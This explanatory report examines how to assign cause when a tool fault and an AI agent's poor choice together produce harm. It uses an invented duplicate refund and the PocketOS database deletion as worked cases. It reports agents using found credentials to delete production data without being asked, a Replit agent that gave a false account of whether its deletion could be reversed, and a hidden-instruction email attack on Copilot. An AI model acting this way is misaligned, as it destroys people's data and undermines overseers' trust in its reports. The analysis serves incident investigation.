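# Assigning Cause When a Tool Fault and an AI Agent's Poor Decision Together Cause Harm

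## What a joint failure is, and one example used throughout

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on the world instead of only answering questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists research reports, online shopping and software development among the tasks agents can do. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a possible shift from transactions that a person explicitly orders to transactions that an agent decides to start. When the use of an agent leads to harm, there is sometimes more than one correct answer to what caused it, because something around the agent broke and the model then chose badly.

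The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool (a browser, a database, a payment service) and the values to pass to it. Software called the scaffolding or harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as text. This round trip is a tool call. The model then writes the next request, and the loop may run for dozens or hundreds of steps. The returned text can differ from what the tool did, and the agent can discover the difference only by making another call or asking a person.

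The agent's trajectory records this loop in order: the agent's inputs, written reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that testing and debugging should start from the trajectory, because many failures are visible nowhere else. An agent can make a mistake at an early step that has no visible consequence until much later. But the trajectory contains only the payment service's reply, not a record of what the service did, and Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

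### A refund sent twice

In an invented case, a shop's customer-service agent has to refund a customer $500. It calls the payment tool, and the payment service sends the money, but the confirmation gets lost and the tool reports a timeout, which means no reply came within the allowed time. The agent also has a status tool that would have shown at once that the refund had gone through, but it sends the refund again without checking. The payment service has no way of recognising the repeat, so it pays the customer twice and the shop loses $500.

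| Step | In the trajectory | At the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a $500 refund | Service sends $500 |
| 2 | Tool reports a timeout | Refund complete, confirmation lost |
| 3 | No status check | Status record would show "complete" |
| 4 | Agent requests a $500 refund again | Service sends another $500 |
| 5 | Tool reports success | Customer holds $1,000, of which the shop owed $500 |

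The example stipulates that a status check would have worked, which is an important assumption. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) points out that the same timeout can occur when the request never ran, when it ran but the reply was lost, or when it is still on its way and will run later. Li built a sandbox of six simulated services, kept a ledger of every action that took effect, and ran 25,930 episodes. When only the reply was lost, six frontier models instructed to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the original request was still in flight, a check found nothing, and the frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes.

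The refund example is the lost-reply case, where checking settles the matter. (In Li's sandbox the refund tool happens to be one that an agent can safely call twice, so the second call would have done nothing. The duplicates there came from actions like emails, tickets and deployments.)

### Fault, decision, joint failure

An environmental fault is a defect outside the model that the people responsible for the system did not intend. It may lie in a tool, a tool's output, the agent's permissions or instructions, or the setup of a test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants such faults in running agents: calls that fail or arrive late, requests that go to the wrong tool or repeat endlessly, corrupted outputs, and guardrails that do not trigger. Some faults are much easier to miss than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents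 treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but treated a plausible wrong value as one in 58.8%.

In the refund case, the fault is the lost confirmation. The timeout message was accurate, since no reply arrived in time, but the shop relies on the payment tool to report what happened to the payment, and it failed to do so. The payment service's inability to recognise a repeat is a fault only if someone intended the service to have that ability. Otherwise, the service worked as designed but lacked a safeguard that may be well worth adding.

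A poor decision is a choice by the model that falls short of a stated standard, given the information it had or could have obtained. Without an explicit standard, calling a decision poor means only that somebody disliked the outcome. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a usable standard for timeouts. An agent may retry if the evidence establishes that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or if the provider guarantees that a repeat under the same idempotency key (a label by which the service recognises the original request) will not act twice. The refunding agent had neither the evidence nor the guarantee. This report calls its resend a "decision" without assuming a human-like mental state behind it, just as Ezell and colleagues treat errors of this kind as observable flaws in output or behaviour.

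A joint failure is a harmful outcome to which both an environmental fault and a poor decision contributed. In the refund example, "the tool failed" and "the model failed" are both true, but each leaves out the other cause. The agent had no occasion to resend anything until the confirmation went missing, but a timeout does not mean a payment has failed, and the agent could have learned the truth with one more call. This pattern is familiar in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes the ordinary case of concurrent causes as one in which each factor is necessary for the harm and the factors are sufficient only together. Each wrongdoer in such a case can commonly be held liable for the whole harm, so a second cause is not in itself a defence.

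People do give half-answers like these in practice. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, had a 13-hour outage in one region. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* relays the Financial Times account, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI, because a misconfigured role could cause the same issue with any developer tool or with manual work.

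The two accounts hardly conflict. If both are right, the misconfigured role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon is right that the permission fault was dangerous with or without an AI agent, but the agent's choice may still have contributed to this outage, and Amazon doesn't mention that choice in its statement. The newspaper's account doesn't show that the choice was poor, either, because that depends on what Kiro could have known about the environment it deleted.

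### Four purposes for a finding

A good answer depends on who is asking. An engineer repairing the system wants the factor whose change would best prevent the next loss, which may be the cheapest thing to fix rather than the worst mistake. An evaluator scoring a model wants to know how well it decides, so the answer must exclude the effects of luck and broken equipment. A court assigning liability asks whose conduct fell below what the law requires and how much of the harm that party must pay for. Because the model has no money, that party would be a company that built it, deployed it or ran the tool. An insurer deciding on cover asks whether the policy covers or excludes the cause of the loss, and the quality of anyone's conduct may not matter.

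*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the goal of repair can shape a finding of cause. Its system inspects the conversations of a food-delivery company's customer-service agent and sorts each confirmed failure by cause: the model's behaviour, the written policy or prompt, the tool or harness, the inspection itself, or the infrastructure. Only failures of model behaviour become training data. If a tool defect came first, the case goes to component repair even if the model erred afterwards, because the model's later decisions rested on a corrupted state. The worry is that training on such cases would teach the model to work around a broken tool. Cases whose cause can't be isolated stay labelled as having several causes or an unknown one.

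Under that rule, the refund example is a tool case, and the careless resend is ignored. This is sensible for choosing training data. But an evaluator who used the rule would almost never count a careless resend against any model, because agents resend payments only after something has already gone wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives evaluators the related advice to rule out the test apparatus before faulting the agent. That helps when a broken dependency makes a correct action look defective, but in the refund example the tool broke and the action was also wrong. The same work describes its failure categories as a vocabulary rather than a forced partition, because many failures involve a chain of events across several categories. This approach suits joint failures better than the single-error labels of some agent benchmarks.

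For insurance the choice of description can decide the claim. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and they write that the coverage problem "begins with causation". One and the same loss may look like a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or an AI-specific event, and each framing points to a different kind of policy. Describe the lost $500 as an error in payment software and one insurer may owe it; describe it as an AI agent's error and an AI exclusion may take the cover away. (Their study draws on public materials, so it maps the positions insurers announce and not the claims they pay.)

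### Contribution, quality and responsibility

People in these disputes often confuse three questions: whether a factor contributed to the harm, how good the decision was, and who should answer for the harm. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, an article on American tort law, Wright (2001) insists on separating the legal versions of these questions. Whether conduct contributed to the harm is an empirical question, while whether it was wrongful and how far legal responsibility for its consequences should extend are normative questions. The word "cause" makes them easy to confuse, because people sometimes use it for anything that contributed and sometimes only for the contributor that seems most significant for their purpose.

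The law's traditional term for a cause close enough to carry liability, "proximate cause", has itself caused confusion. Wright cites a study in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed took it to mean an "approximate" or "estimated" cause, or something invented. Open Casebook explains that the American Law Institute's latest restatement of tort law uses "scope of liability" instead, because the issue is whether the defendant should be responsible for the injury, not whether the defendant caused it.

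Experiments with agents show that a poor decision can turn out harmless and that a good one can contribute to harm. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a timeout, a valid key for retrying safely, and an invalid extra key labelled "candidate recovery key". In 11 of 40 decisions it retried with the invalid key, which their rule forbids. They then replayed each decision in three hidden situations that fitted the same evidence. Where the original attempt had failed without effect, all 11 retries produced exactly the intended result. In the other two situations, they created duplicates. Whether the same poor decision did harm therefore depended only on facts hidden from the model.

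Li's in-flight requests are the reverse case. An agent that checks, finds no trace of its first request and sends it again has clearly contributed to the duplicate, even though it took the precaution that the refunding agent skipped. Li holds that the only correct move there is to escalate to a person or report the outcome as uncertain. That is a claim about the standard of care, and whether it is right doesn't change how many times the action took effect.

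Suppose an investigator has established that the lost confirmation and the resend both contributed to the duplicate refund, and that the resend was careless. It is still undecided who bears the $500 loss. The shop chose to let an agent issue refunds unsupervised, the developer trained a model that resends without checking, the payment company ran a service that cannot recognise a repeated request, and the customer has money that the shop did not owe. The answer depends on contracts, statutes and ideas of fairness, so more evidence about the timeout cannot settle it alone.

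Wright asks first whether conduct was wrongful, then whether it contributed to the harm, and finally how far responsibility extends. Conduct comes first because we can't test whether the faulty part of the agent's conduct made a difference until we have said which part was faulty. The faulty part here was the resend without a check. Handling the refund at all also contributed to the loss, but only in a trivial sense.

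The investigator therefore first reconstructs the event, then judges the decision by what the agent could have known at the time. The next step is replay, which means running the agent again from a chosen point with one factor changed. Replay changed the findings on several cyber-test incidents of 2026. If either factor alone would have caused the harm, removing one does not prevent it, so the investigator needs a different test of contribution. The rules that pick out one main cause, let one kind of cause decide the matter, or divide the harm into percentages become useful only after these steps.

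## Reconstructing the event: faults, information, decisions and missing safeguards

The table of the double refund has one column for the agent's trajectory and one for what the payment service did. To assign cause, an investigator also needs a column for what the agent decided at each step and one for which safeguard could have stopped the action. At the step where the shop lost its money, the four columns would show that the first refund had gone through, the tool had reported a timeout, the agent resent the refund without checking, and the service could not recognise a repeated request.

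Each column needs its own evidence, and different companies often hold it. The trajectory records what information reached the agent and what the agent did. The service's own logs record the true state of the environment, and the shop may have to request them from the payment company. Missing safeguards don't appear in any log, so the investigator finds them by reading configurations and documentation and by working out what could have blocked or reversed each step.

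The column for missing safeguards needs a limit, or it could include every safeguard anyone might have built. A workable limit is to list a safeguard only if someone had promised it, the same system already had it elsewhere, or it is ordinary practice for actions of that kind. Listing a safeguard doesn't mean that anyone was at fault for leaving it out.

The column for what reached the agent should include only what the agent had received when it made the decision. In the refund example, the status record existed but the agent never requested it, so the record belongs under the true state, with a note that one call would have fetched it. Otherwise, facts that people learned after the loss end up in the account of the decision.

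### Three kinds of factor and the records behind them

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that helps fill these columns. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's error back to supervision and company practice. System factors are the fixed properties of an agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to each use: the task definition, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or carries out an action. These errors are closest to the harm in the causal chain, but they result from system and contextual factors.

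In the refund example, the lost confirmation is contextual, since a tool did not function as intended. The resend is a cognitive error, but of which kind? The agent may have taken the timeout to mean that the payment had failed, which is an error of understanding, or it may have registered the uncertainty and resent anyway, which is an error of decision-making. If training had rewarded the model for closing cases quickly, that would be a system factor. (System factors are not the same as faults of the model. A defective prompt or harness is a system factor in this scheme, although it lies outside the model and counts here as an environmental fault.)

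The framework also links each kind of factor to the records that could confirm it. Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps are relevant to all three kinds, change logs and system documentation to system factors, and records about the tools to contextual factors. For joint failures, the most useful of these records is probably the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. In the refund example, only that record would show that the first payment had gone through. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record how the agent gained access to each tool, for instance whether a user supplied the credentials.

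Some of these records disappear quickly. When the framework came out in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. An investigator should therefore ask for the records to be preserved before starting the analysis.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how missing records limit an investigation. Hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. They used public advisories to identify the malicious email and the filters that failed to catch it, but could not determine whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. These two errors need different fixes, and only the full logs and reasoning traces could help distinguish them.

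The framework allows for mixed causes. An incident has a chain of causes, and an analyst may put one factor in two categories if that helps to find a fix. But the framework only generates hypotheses about causes. It has no test of whether a factor made a difference and no way to weigh one factor against another, so an investigator could finish with seven true statements about an agent when only two of them explain the loss.

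### Evidence that would support an insurance claim

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called CER, built around an insurer's need for proof that will survive a dispute. The paper distinguishes reconstructing an event from reconstructing a state. The event may be simple, such as a database disappearing at a certain time. The state is everything the AI system consisted of at that moment, including its active instructions, retrieved context, model version, tools, credentials and approvals. Much of this changes while an agent works, so nobody can inspect it afterwards unless someone kept a record.

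The letters stand for three scores, each from 0 to 3. C, the control boundary, measures whether anything enforced the limits on what the system could do. A permission system that refuses a deletion request counts in full, and human review counts in part. A prohibition in the prompt alone does not count, since the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. E measures how well a reviewer can reconstruct the state and the causal chain from the surviving records. R measures whether the organisation holds insurance that covers such a loss. Scoring C in effect requires reviewers to record the missing safeguard, which the scheme of Ezell and colleagues does not.

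Evidence is "claim-grade" if an independent reviewer could reach findings "without relying on the insured's memory or narrative". It has to answer five questions:

1. How was the system set up at the time?
2. Which instructions and information influenced it?
3. Which limits were in force, and what was it authorised to do?
4. What did it produce or do?
5. By what steps did this lead to the loss?

If any of these questions can't be answered, the evidence is insufficient. Leung and colleagues list seven families of records to look for: instructions, inputs, the model, tools and identities, human approvals, the resulting actions, and the loss itself. In their view, a record of the run that nobody can alter is usually enough, even if the agent can't be rerun perfectly, though a dispute about the model's own behaviour may require its vendor to preserve the exact version. They also warn that a complete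 record can still mislead a reviewer, who may recover a memory file exactly as the agent read it without noticing that an attacker had planted it.

CER covers a loss with mixed causes, such as a human error that an AI error made worse, if the AI system's behaviour was a "substantial factor" in producing it. It excludes the loss if the system's role was trivial or non-causal. Where several components interacted, the reviewer scores the whole pipeline and notes the limiting component. Leung and colleagues do not explain how to tell a substantial factor from a trivial one or how to divide a loss between causes. None of the three scores measures the quality of the agent's decision.

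### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account on X the next day, in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

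According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at PocketOS's infrastructure provider, Railway. Deleting the volume required an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which required no confirmation. The whole episode took nine seconds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article that draws on an interview with Crane, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

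| | True state | What reached the agent | What the agent did | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch | Something in staging had the wrong credentials | Some sign of the mismatch; its wording is not public | Chose deletion as the repair, without asking | Enforced approval for destructive steps |
| Access token | A token for domain work had full account authority | The token, in an unrelated file | Used it for a different purpose | A narrower token, or one stored out of reach |
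| Deletion interface | The API deleted volumes at once, and this one held live data | A volume identifier, perhaps beside an ambiguous name | Sent the request | Confirmation, or the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard had |
| Backup design | Deleting the volume also removed its backups from view; offsite copies survived | Unknown; Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Went ahead, by its own later account without reading that documentation | A recent backup held separately by PocketOS |

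The third column has the weakest support. The published command identifies the volume by a string of characters, not by its name, so the agent must have obtained that string from somewhere. Identical names could have misled it when it did so. No public account reproduces the output in which the identifier appeared. That output matters because an agent that deleted a volume clearly labelled "production" made a much worse choice than one that deleted a volume whose label could have referred to either environment.

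The deletion interface is also hard to classify. A fault, as defined here, is a departure from what the responsible people intended. Railway's documentation stated that the request would permanently delete a volume, which suggests that the interface worked as designed but lacked a safeguard. But Crane reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, wrote in response that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", and Railway describes itself as a company whose every action should be reversible. These statements suggest a fault. The interface contributed to the harm either way, so the investigator can record both descriptions.

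On 28 April, Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He agrees with Crane on the main sequence of events: the agent found a token on the user's machine, nobody had told it to delete anything, and the API carried out the deletion immediately. Their accounts differ on the token and the backups.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no scopes, so each one gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that a user can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. But none of the scopes he lists limits the type of operation, so a token for managing live domains might still have been able to delete live volumes. If so, saying that "the right scope existed"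 overstates what PocketOS could have done. Dated screenshots of the token page and a test of each scope would settle this.

Railway's own statements also differ on how the agent got the token. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quotes Cooper as saying that the customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token". Abdelwahab says that the agent found it. If PocketOS granted the token, the agent's use of it belongs mainly under permissions. If the agent went looking for it, the search and the use are the agent's choices and need their own entries.

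Crane's post is out of date on the backups. He wrote that the volume's backups had been deleted with it and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Both sides told Leib that Railway had restored the data, and Crane says it did so on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of the chief executive learning of the problem. Leung and colleagues, writing in June, still describe the backups as lost.

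The correction changes the harm that needs explaining from a permanent loss of three months of records to a disruption of more than a day. It also adds a cause, because if the restoration took 30 minutes, most of the disruption came from the time it took to reach someone who could do it. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer 30 hours later. A complete timeline would need another row for the recovery, in which the agent had no part.

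News reports are useful for dates and direct quotations, but less useful for establishing which company supplied which tool. Leib's report describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, while Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates it. Both are wrong, and either error would shift responsibility to the wrong company.

Leung and colleagues score the incident C0 (no enforceable boundary), E2 (records good enough for an operational reconstruction) and R1 (uncertain insurance). The C0 is hard to dispute. The E2 looks generous, because their scale requires correlated logs for that score, and reviewers are supposed to choose the lower score when in doubt. The public has seen one command and a founder's narrative, but no prompts, tool traces or access logs. Leung and colleagues also write that PocketOS's instructions apparently prohibited touching production,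 but neither of the two rules in Crane's post mentions production. One forbids guessing, and the other forbids destructive commands in git (a tool for managing versions of code) unless the user requests them.

### Errors in reading the record

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent answered that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. Crane subtitled his post "It Confessed in Writing", and many readers took the answer as the explanation. A language model asked for a reason produces text that fits the conversation so far. It has no stored record of how it arrived at the earlier action, so the reason it gives may not be the actual one. The 2026 cyber-test incidents include other self-explanations that proved unreliable.

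The statement is still useful as a list of things to check. An investigator can confirm from the prompts that nobody had asked for a deletion, and can see from the tool calls whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The agent's claim that it "guessed" is a hypothesis about the model's processing. The reasoning trace from before the request would be better evidence for it, though not conclusive. The claim that it broke every rule is doubtful, since the deletion was not a git command. Gizmodo also noticed odd punctuation and spacing in the published text, so the investigator should get the original from the logs.

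In an earlier case, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted business records during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries". According to Leung and colleagues, the agent also said that the deletion could not be rolled back, which was false. Someone who believed the confession because it sounded frank would have had the same reason to believe the false claim and give up on recovering the data.

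Another mistake is to stop at the first fault, whether it is the agent's decision or an error in the setup around it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Fortune (2026) gives a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the "root cause" of a similar case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live course database while using the agent Claude Code. Grigorev himself wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out the changes from end to end. The setup mistake explains why the automation confused live systems with disposable ones, but not why nobody reviewed the deletion.

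People involved in an incident also tend to stop tracing its causes before they reach their own part in it. Crane sums up the incident as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backup architecture. The blogger genxjamerican (2026) objects in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that this leaves out Crane. A personal blog is weak evidence, but Crane's own post shows that PocketOS kept the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup of its own. Cooper's phrase "rogue customer AI" likewise puts the emphasis on the customer's AI rather than on Railway's interface.

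A missing safeguard is the easiest factor to leave out of a narrative, because narratives describe things that happened. In this case, an earlier loss reveals it. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two conflicting volumes through the same API request. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window but that the API "bypasses this safeguard". Railway therefore knew of the gap, and a person had already lost production data through it.

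Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours, and gave the agent incident as the reason. The earlier loss shows that the missing delay was dangerous no matter who sent the request. That doesn't excuse the agent, which chose to delete a volume when its task didn't require it.

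## Judging the decision by what the agent could have known

In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man's hayrick caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. His neighbours had repeatedly warned him of the danger. He believed the hay was safe, but the court held him liable. Law schools teach the case as the first to use the "reasonable person" standard, which asks how a person of ordinary prudence would have acted in the same circumstances. As Hurwitz and Lu point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026), the hayrick's owner would probably have escaped liability if he had heeded the warnings and the hay had burned regardless.

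An investigator should judge an agent's decision the same way, by what the agent knew and could easily have found out, and disregard the outcome. Here the standard only measures the decision, since nobody can sue a model. Outcomes are a bad guide because the agent often can't tell which one to expect. Li compared 136 pairs of simulated situations that were identical except that a timed-out request had gone through in only one of them. The agent's first action matched in 87% of the pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same situation (82%).

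*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) grades agents by what they could have known. In one test, a tool returns the same server error whether or not the requested action took effect. An agent that repeats the action without checking gets a failure flag, even if the action didn't take effect twice. It also gets one if it never retries an action that did fail, because stopping after every error leaves the user's work undone.

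Documents published after an incident can also introduce hindsight. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, a case Hurwitz and Lu describe, the court refused to treat an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. Likewise, a warning that a tool's maker publishes after an incident can't show what the agent should have known before it. The agent's decision should be judged only on information it could have obtained in time, with the tools and permissions it had.

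The investigator can then ask, in this order, whether the fault was visible, whether contrary evidence was available before the harmful act, how much time or effort a check would have taken, how severe and reversible the action was, and whether anyone had authorised it.

### Visible and silent faults

A visible fault returns an error, while a silent fault returns data of the right type with the wrong content, which the agent can discover only by comparing the data with something else. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, published in October 2026, measures how much this difference matters. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials using 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. Some trials had no fault, and the rest had one. Calls after the fault worked normally, so the agent always had a chance to recover. Kraishan measured whether the agent treated the result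 as a problem, changed its next action, kept calling the same tool, and recovered.

| Planted fault | What the agent received | Treated as a problem | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | A notice that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | An unknown-argument error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
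| None | The correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% |

"Recovered" means the run ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, so the missing tool is the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. The measure covers the state of the simulated system but not what the agent told the user, so the figure for corrupted values does not rule out harm to users. For example, if an agent reads a wrong balance and reports it to a customer, the database is unchanged and the run can still count as recovered.

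The six models were three pairs, each made up of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) and a non-reasoning model from the same family. The reasoning models noticed fewer faults (82.0% against 88.2% for Claude, 78.6% against 82.5% for DeepSeek, and 67.5% against 84.0% for Qwen). They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 percentage points overall, but recovered no more often. The models were small or older, and faults that an agent noticed but didn't mention were counted as unnoticed. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of what current frontier models do, though the gap between visible and silent faults is large enough to take seriously.

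A visible fault puts the agent on notice, which makes ignoring it hard to defend. But noticing an error is only the start. The agent in the refund example responded to the timeout, but without finding out what lay behind it. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, studied this step from noticing to diagnosing. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, contains 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault:

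- documentation that no longer matches the tool
- calls that get garbled on the way to the tool
- tools that crash or time out
- results in an unexpected format
- sources that contradict each other

Every task remained solvable by some route, such as a retry, another tool or a cross-check. Even so, the best of twelve models solved only 51.3%. (The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have since had successors.)

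In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept using tools intensively after the first error without recovering, which Tian and colleagues call "Ineffective Continuation". In another 26.7%, it gave up early. The exact split depends on cut-offs that they set at the median of their own data, but the results show that a long series of calls after an error is not evidence of care. An investigator has to check whether those calls could have distinguished one explanation of the error from another.

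Tian and colleagues also reran failed tasks from a sample of 200. Giving the agents ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while giving them a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Most of the failing agents could therefore have made the repair but had not worked out which one was needed. This makes blame harder to assign, because a task can be solvable once the fault is known but contain few clues to what the fault is. Investigators who say that the agent "could have recovered" should identify the clue that would have led it to the repair.

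### Contrary evidence before the harmful act

When a fault is silent, judging the agent's decision depends on whether it had, or could have had, evidence that contradicted the false data. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fault test can hide this evidence completely. In one of its scenarios, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The tool reports success, but the reservation hasn't changed. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed and only then looks at the reservation. In another, it looks first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that the flight has been changed. The fault and the outcome are the same in both runs, but only in the second had the agent seen that the flight was unchanged before it told the customer otherwise.

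He and colleagues recorded when valid contrary evidence reached the agent and when the agent first used the affected fact. They ran 1,191 faulty episodes with five models, using only cases where the agent could have found the evidence in time by normal means. Their main analysis of the false success message covers 141 runs, and the agent relied on the message in 101 of them.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false success |
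|---|---|
| Before first using the false information | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

In the 17 runs, the agent made a poor decision by almost any standard. In the other 84, it had seen no contradiction when it relied on the message, so the only possible criticism is that it should have checked. That criticism is debatable, because the tool's documentation said that a success message meant the change had gone through, and careful people don't verify every confirmation they receive. The 27 late discoveries raise a separate question about what the agent did next. In 26 of them, it stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, which is to its credit but doesn't undo what it had already done.

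Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, relied on the false message in every run, so a simple failure rate would not distinguish them. But DeepSeek never looked at the reservation again, while Terra looked too late in 20 of 25 runs. The fix for DeepSeek is therefore to give it a reason to check, while Terra needs to check sooner.

The design of the tools also influenced these choices. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the agent saw the evidence in time in none of 115 runs, down from 54, and relied on the false message in all 115, up from 76. An agent may therefore fail to check partly because the interface didn't prompt it to. This belongs in the finding, though it doesn't make the decision a good one.

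Sometimes an agent already has evidence of a tool fault and doesn't act on it. In another SSCBench scenario, the tool moved the return date of a round trip earlier but left the outbound flight unchanged, so the two dates in the record could not both be right. The agents accepted the false date in all 149 runs. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that 14 models, given web search, a code executor and a second AI model as tools, adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there, but still gave the user the corrupted version without a warning.

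An investigator also has to be strict about what counts as contrary evidence. Under the criteria set by He and colleagues, it must come from a source that is at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concerns the same item and request, and is unaffected by the fault. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) shows why the last condition matters. Jeffries studied a research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose search tools worked but whose printed results left out details such as search limits and caps on the number of results. A reader could easily take the list to be complete. In one test, AI verifiers that saw the same incomplete text accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, and rejected them 90 times out of 90 once the text included the missing details. An agent that asked for a second opinion based on the incomplete text would have taken a precaution without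 learning that its answer was wrong, and the fault would lie with the printed text.

### The cost of a check, the stakes and the authority to act

If the agent could have obtained evidence but didn't, the investigator has to decide whether it should have. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that some legal scholars define negligence by the formula P × L > B, and that others dispute it. For a single decision, P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that the first $500 refund had gone through. Resending it without checking then risked $50 on average, and the check would have taken one tool call. Even at one chance in a hundred, the expected loss would be $5, so the agent should have checked.

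This calculation assumes that the check would have revealed the truth. If it would have done so only with probability q, the comparison becomes P × q × L > B. In Li's data, q varied widely. When only the reply had been lost and the agent checked before resending, the agent still created a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the service's records lagged behind events, but in 0.8% if the records were up to date. When the request was still in flight, q was zero for an immediate check, and the useful precaution was to wait or ask someone. Waiting two minutes was enough for a request that took 90 seconds, and added about a minute to the average episode. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait prevented duplicates in only 84% of episodes.

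The frontier models in Li's study duplicated more actions when the service offered a way to look them up (about 30%) than when it didn't (13%). With a lookup available, they trusted a record that couldn't yet show the original request, whereas without one they usually asked the human operator, who knew the answer. An investigator should therefore ask which check a careful agent would have chosen, not only whether the agent checked, because the check it made may have been unable to help.

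An agent may skip a check even when it takes little effort. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, secretly corrupted the results that agents received from mathematical tools, and accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%. An optional verification step improved accuracy only when the model chose to use it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead uses software that checks after an ambiguous failure before allowing a retry, so the model can't skip the check. Duplicates fell significantly in every setting, while task success stayed high. This result supports finding both that the agent could have made the check with little effort and that the operator could have enforced it.

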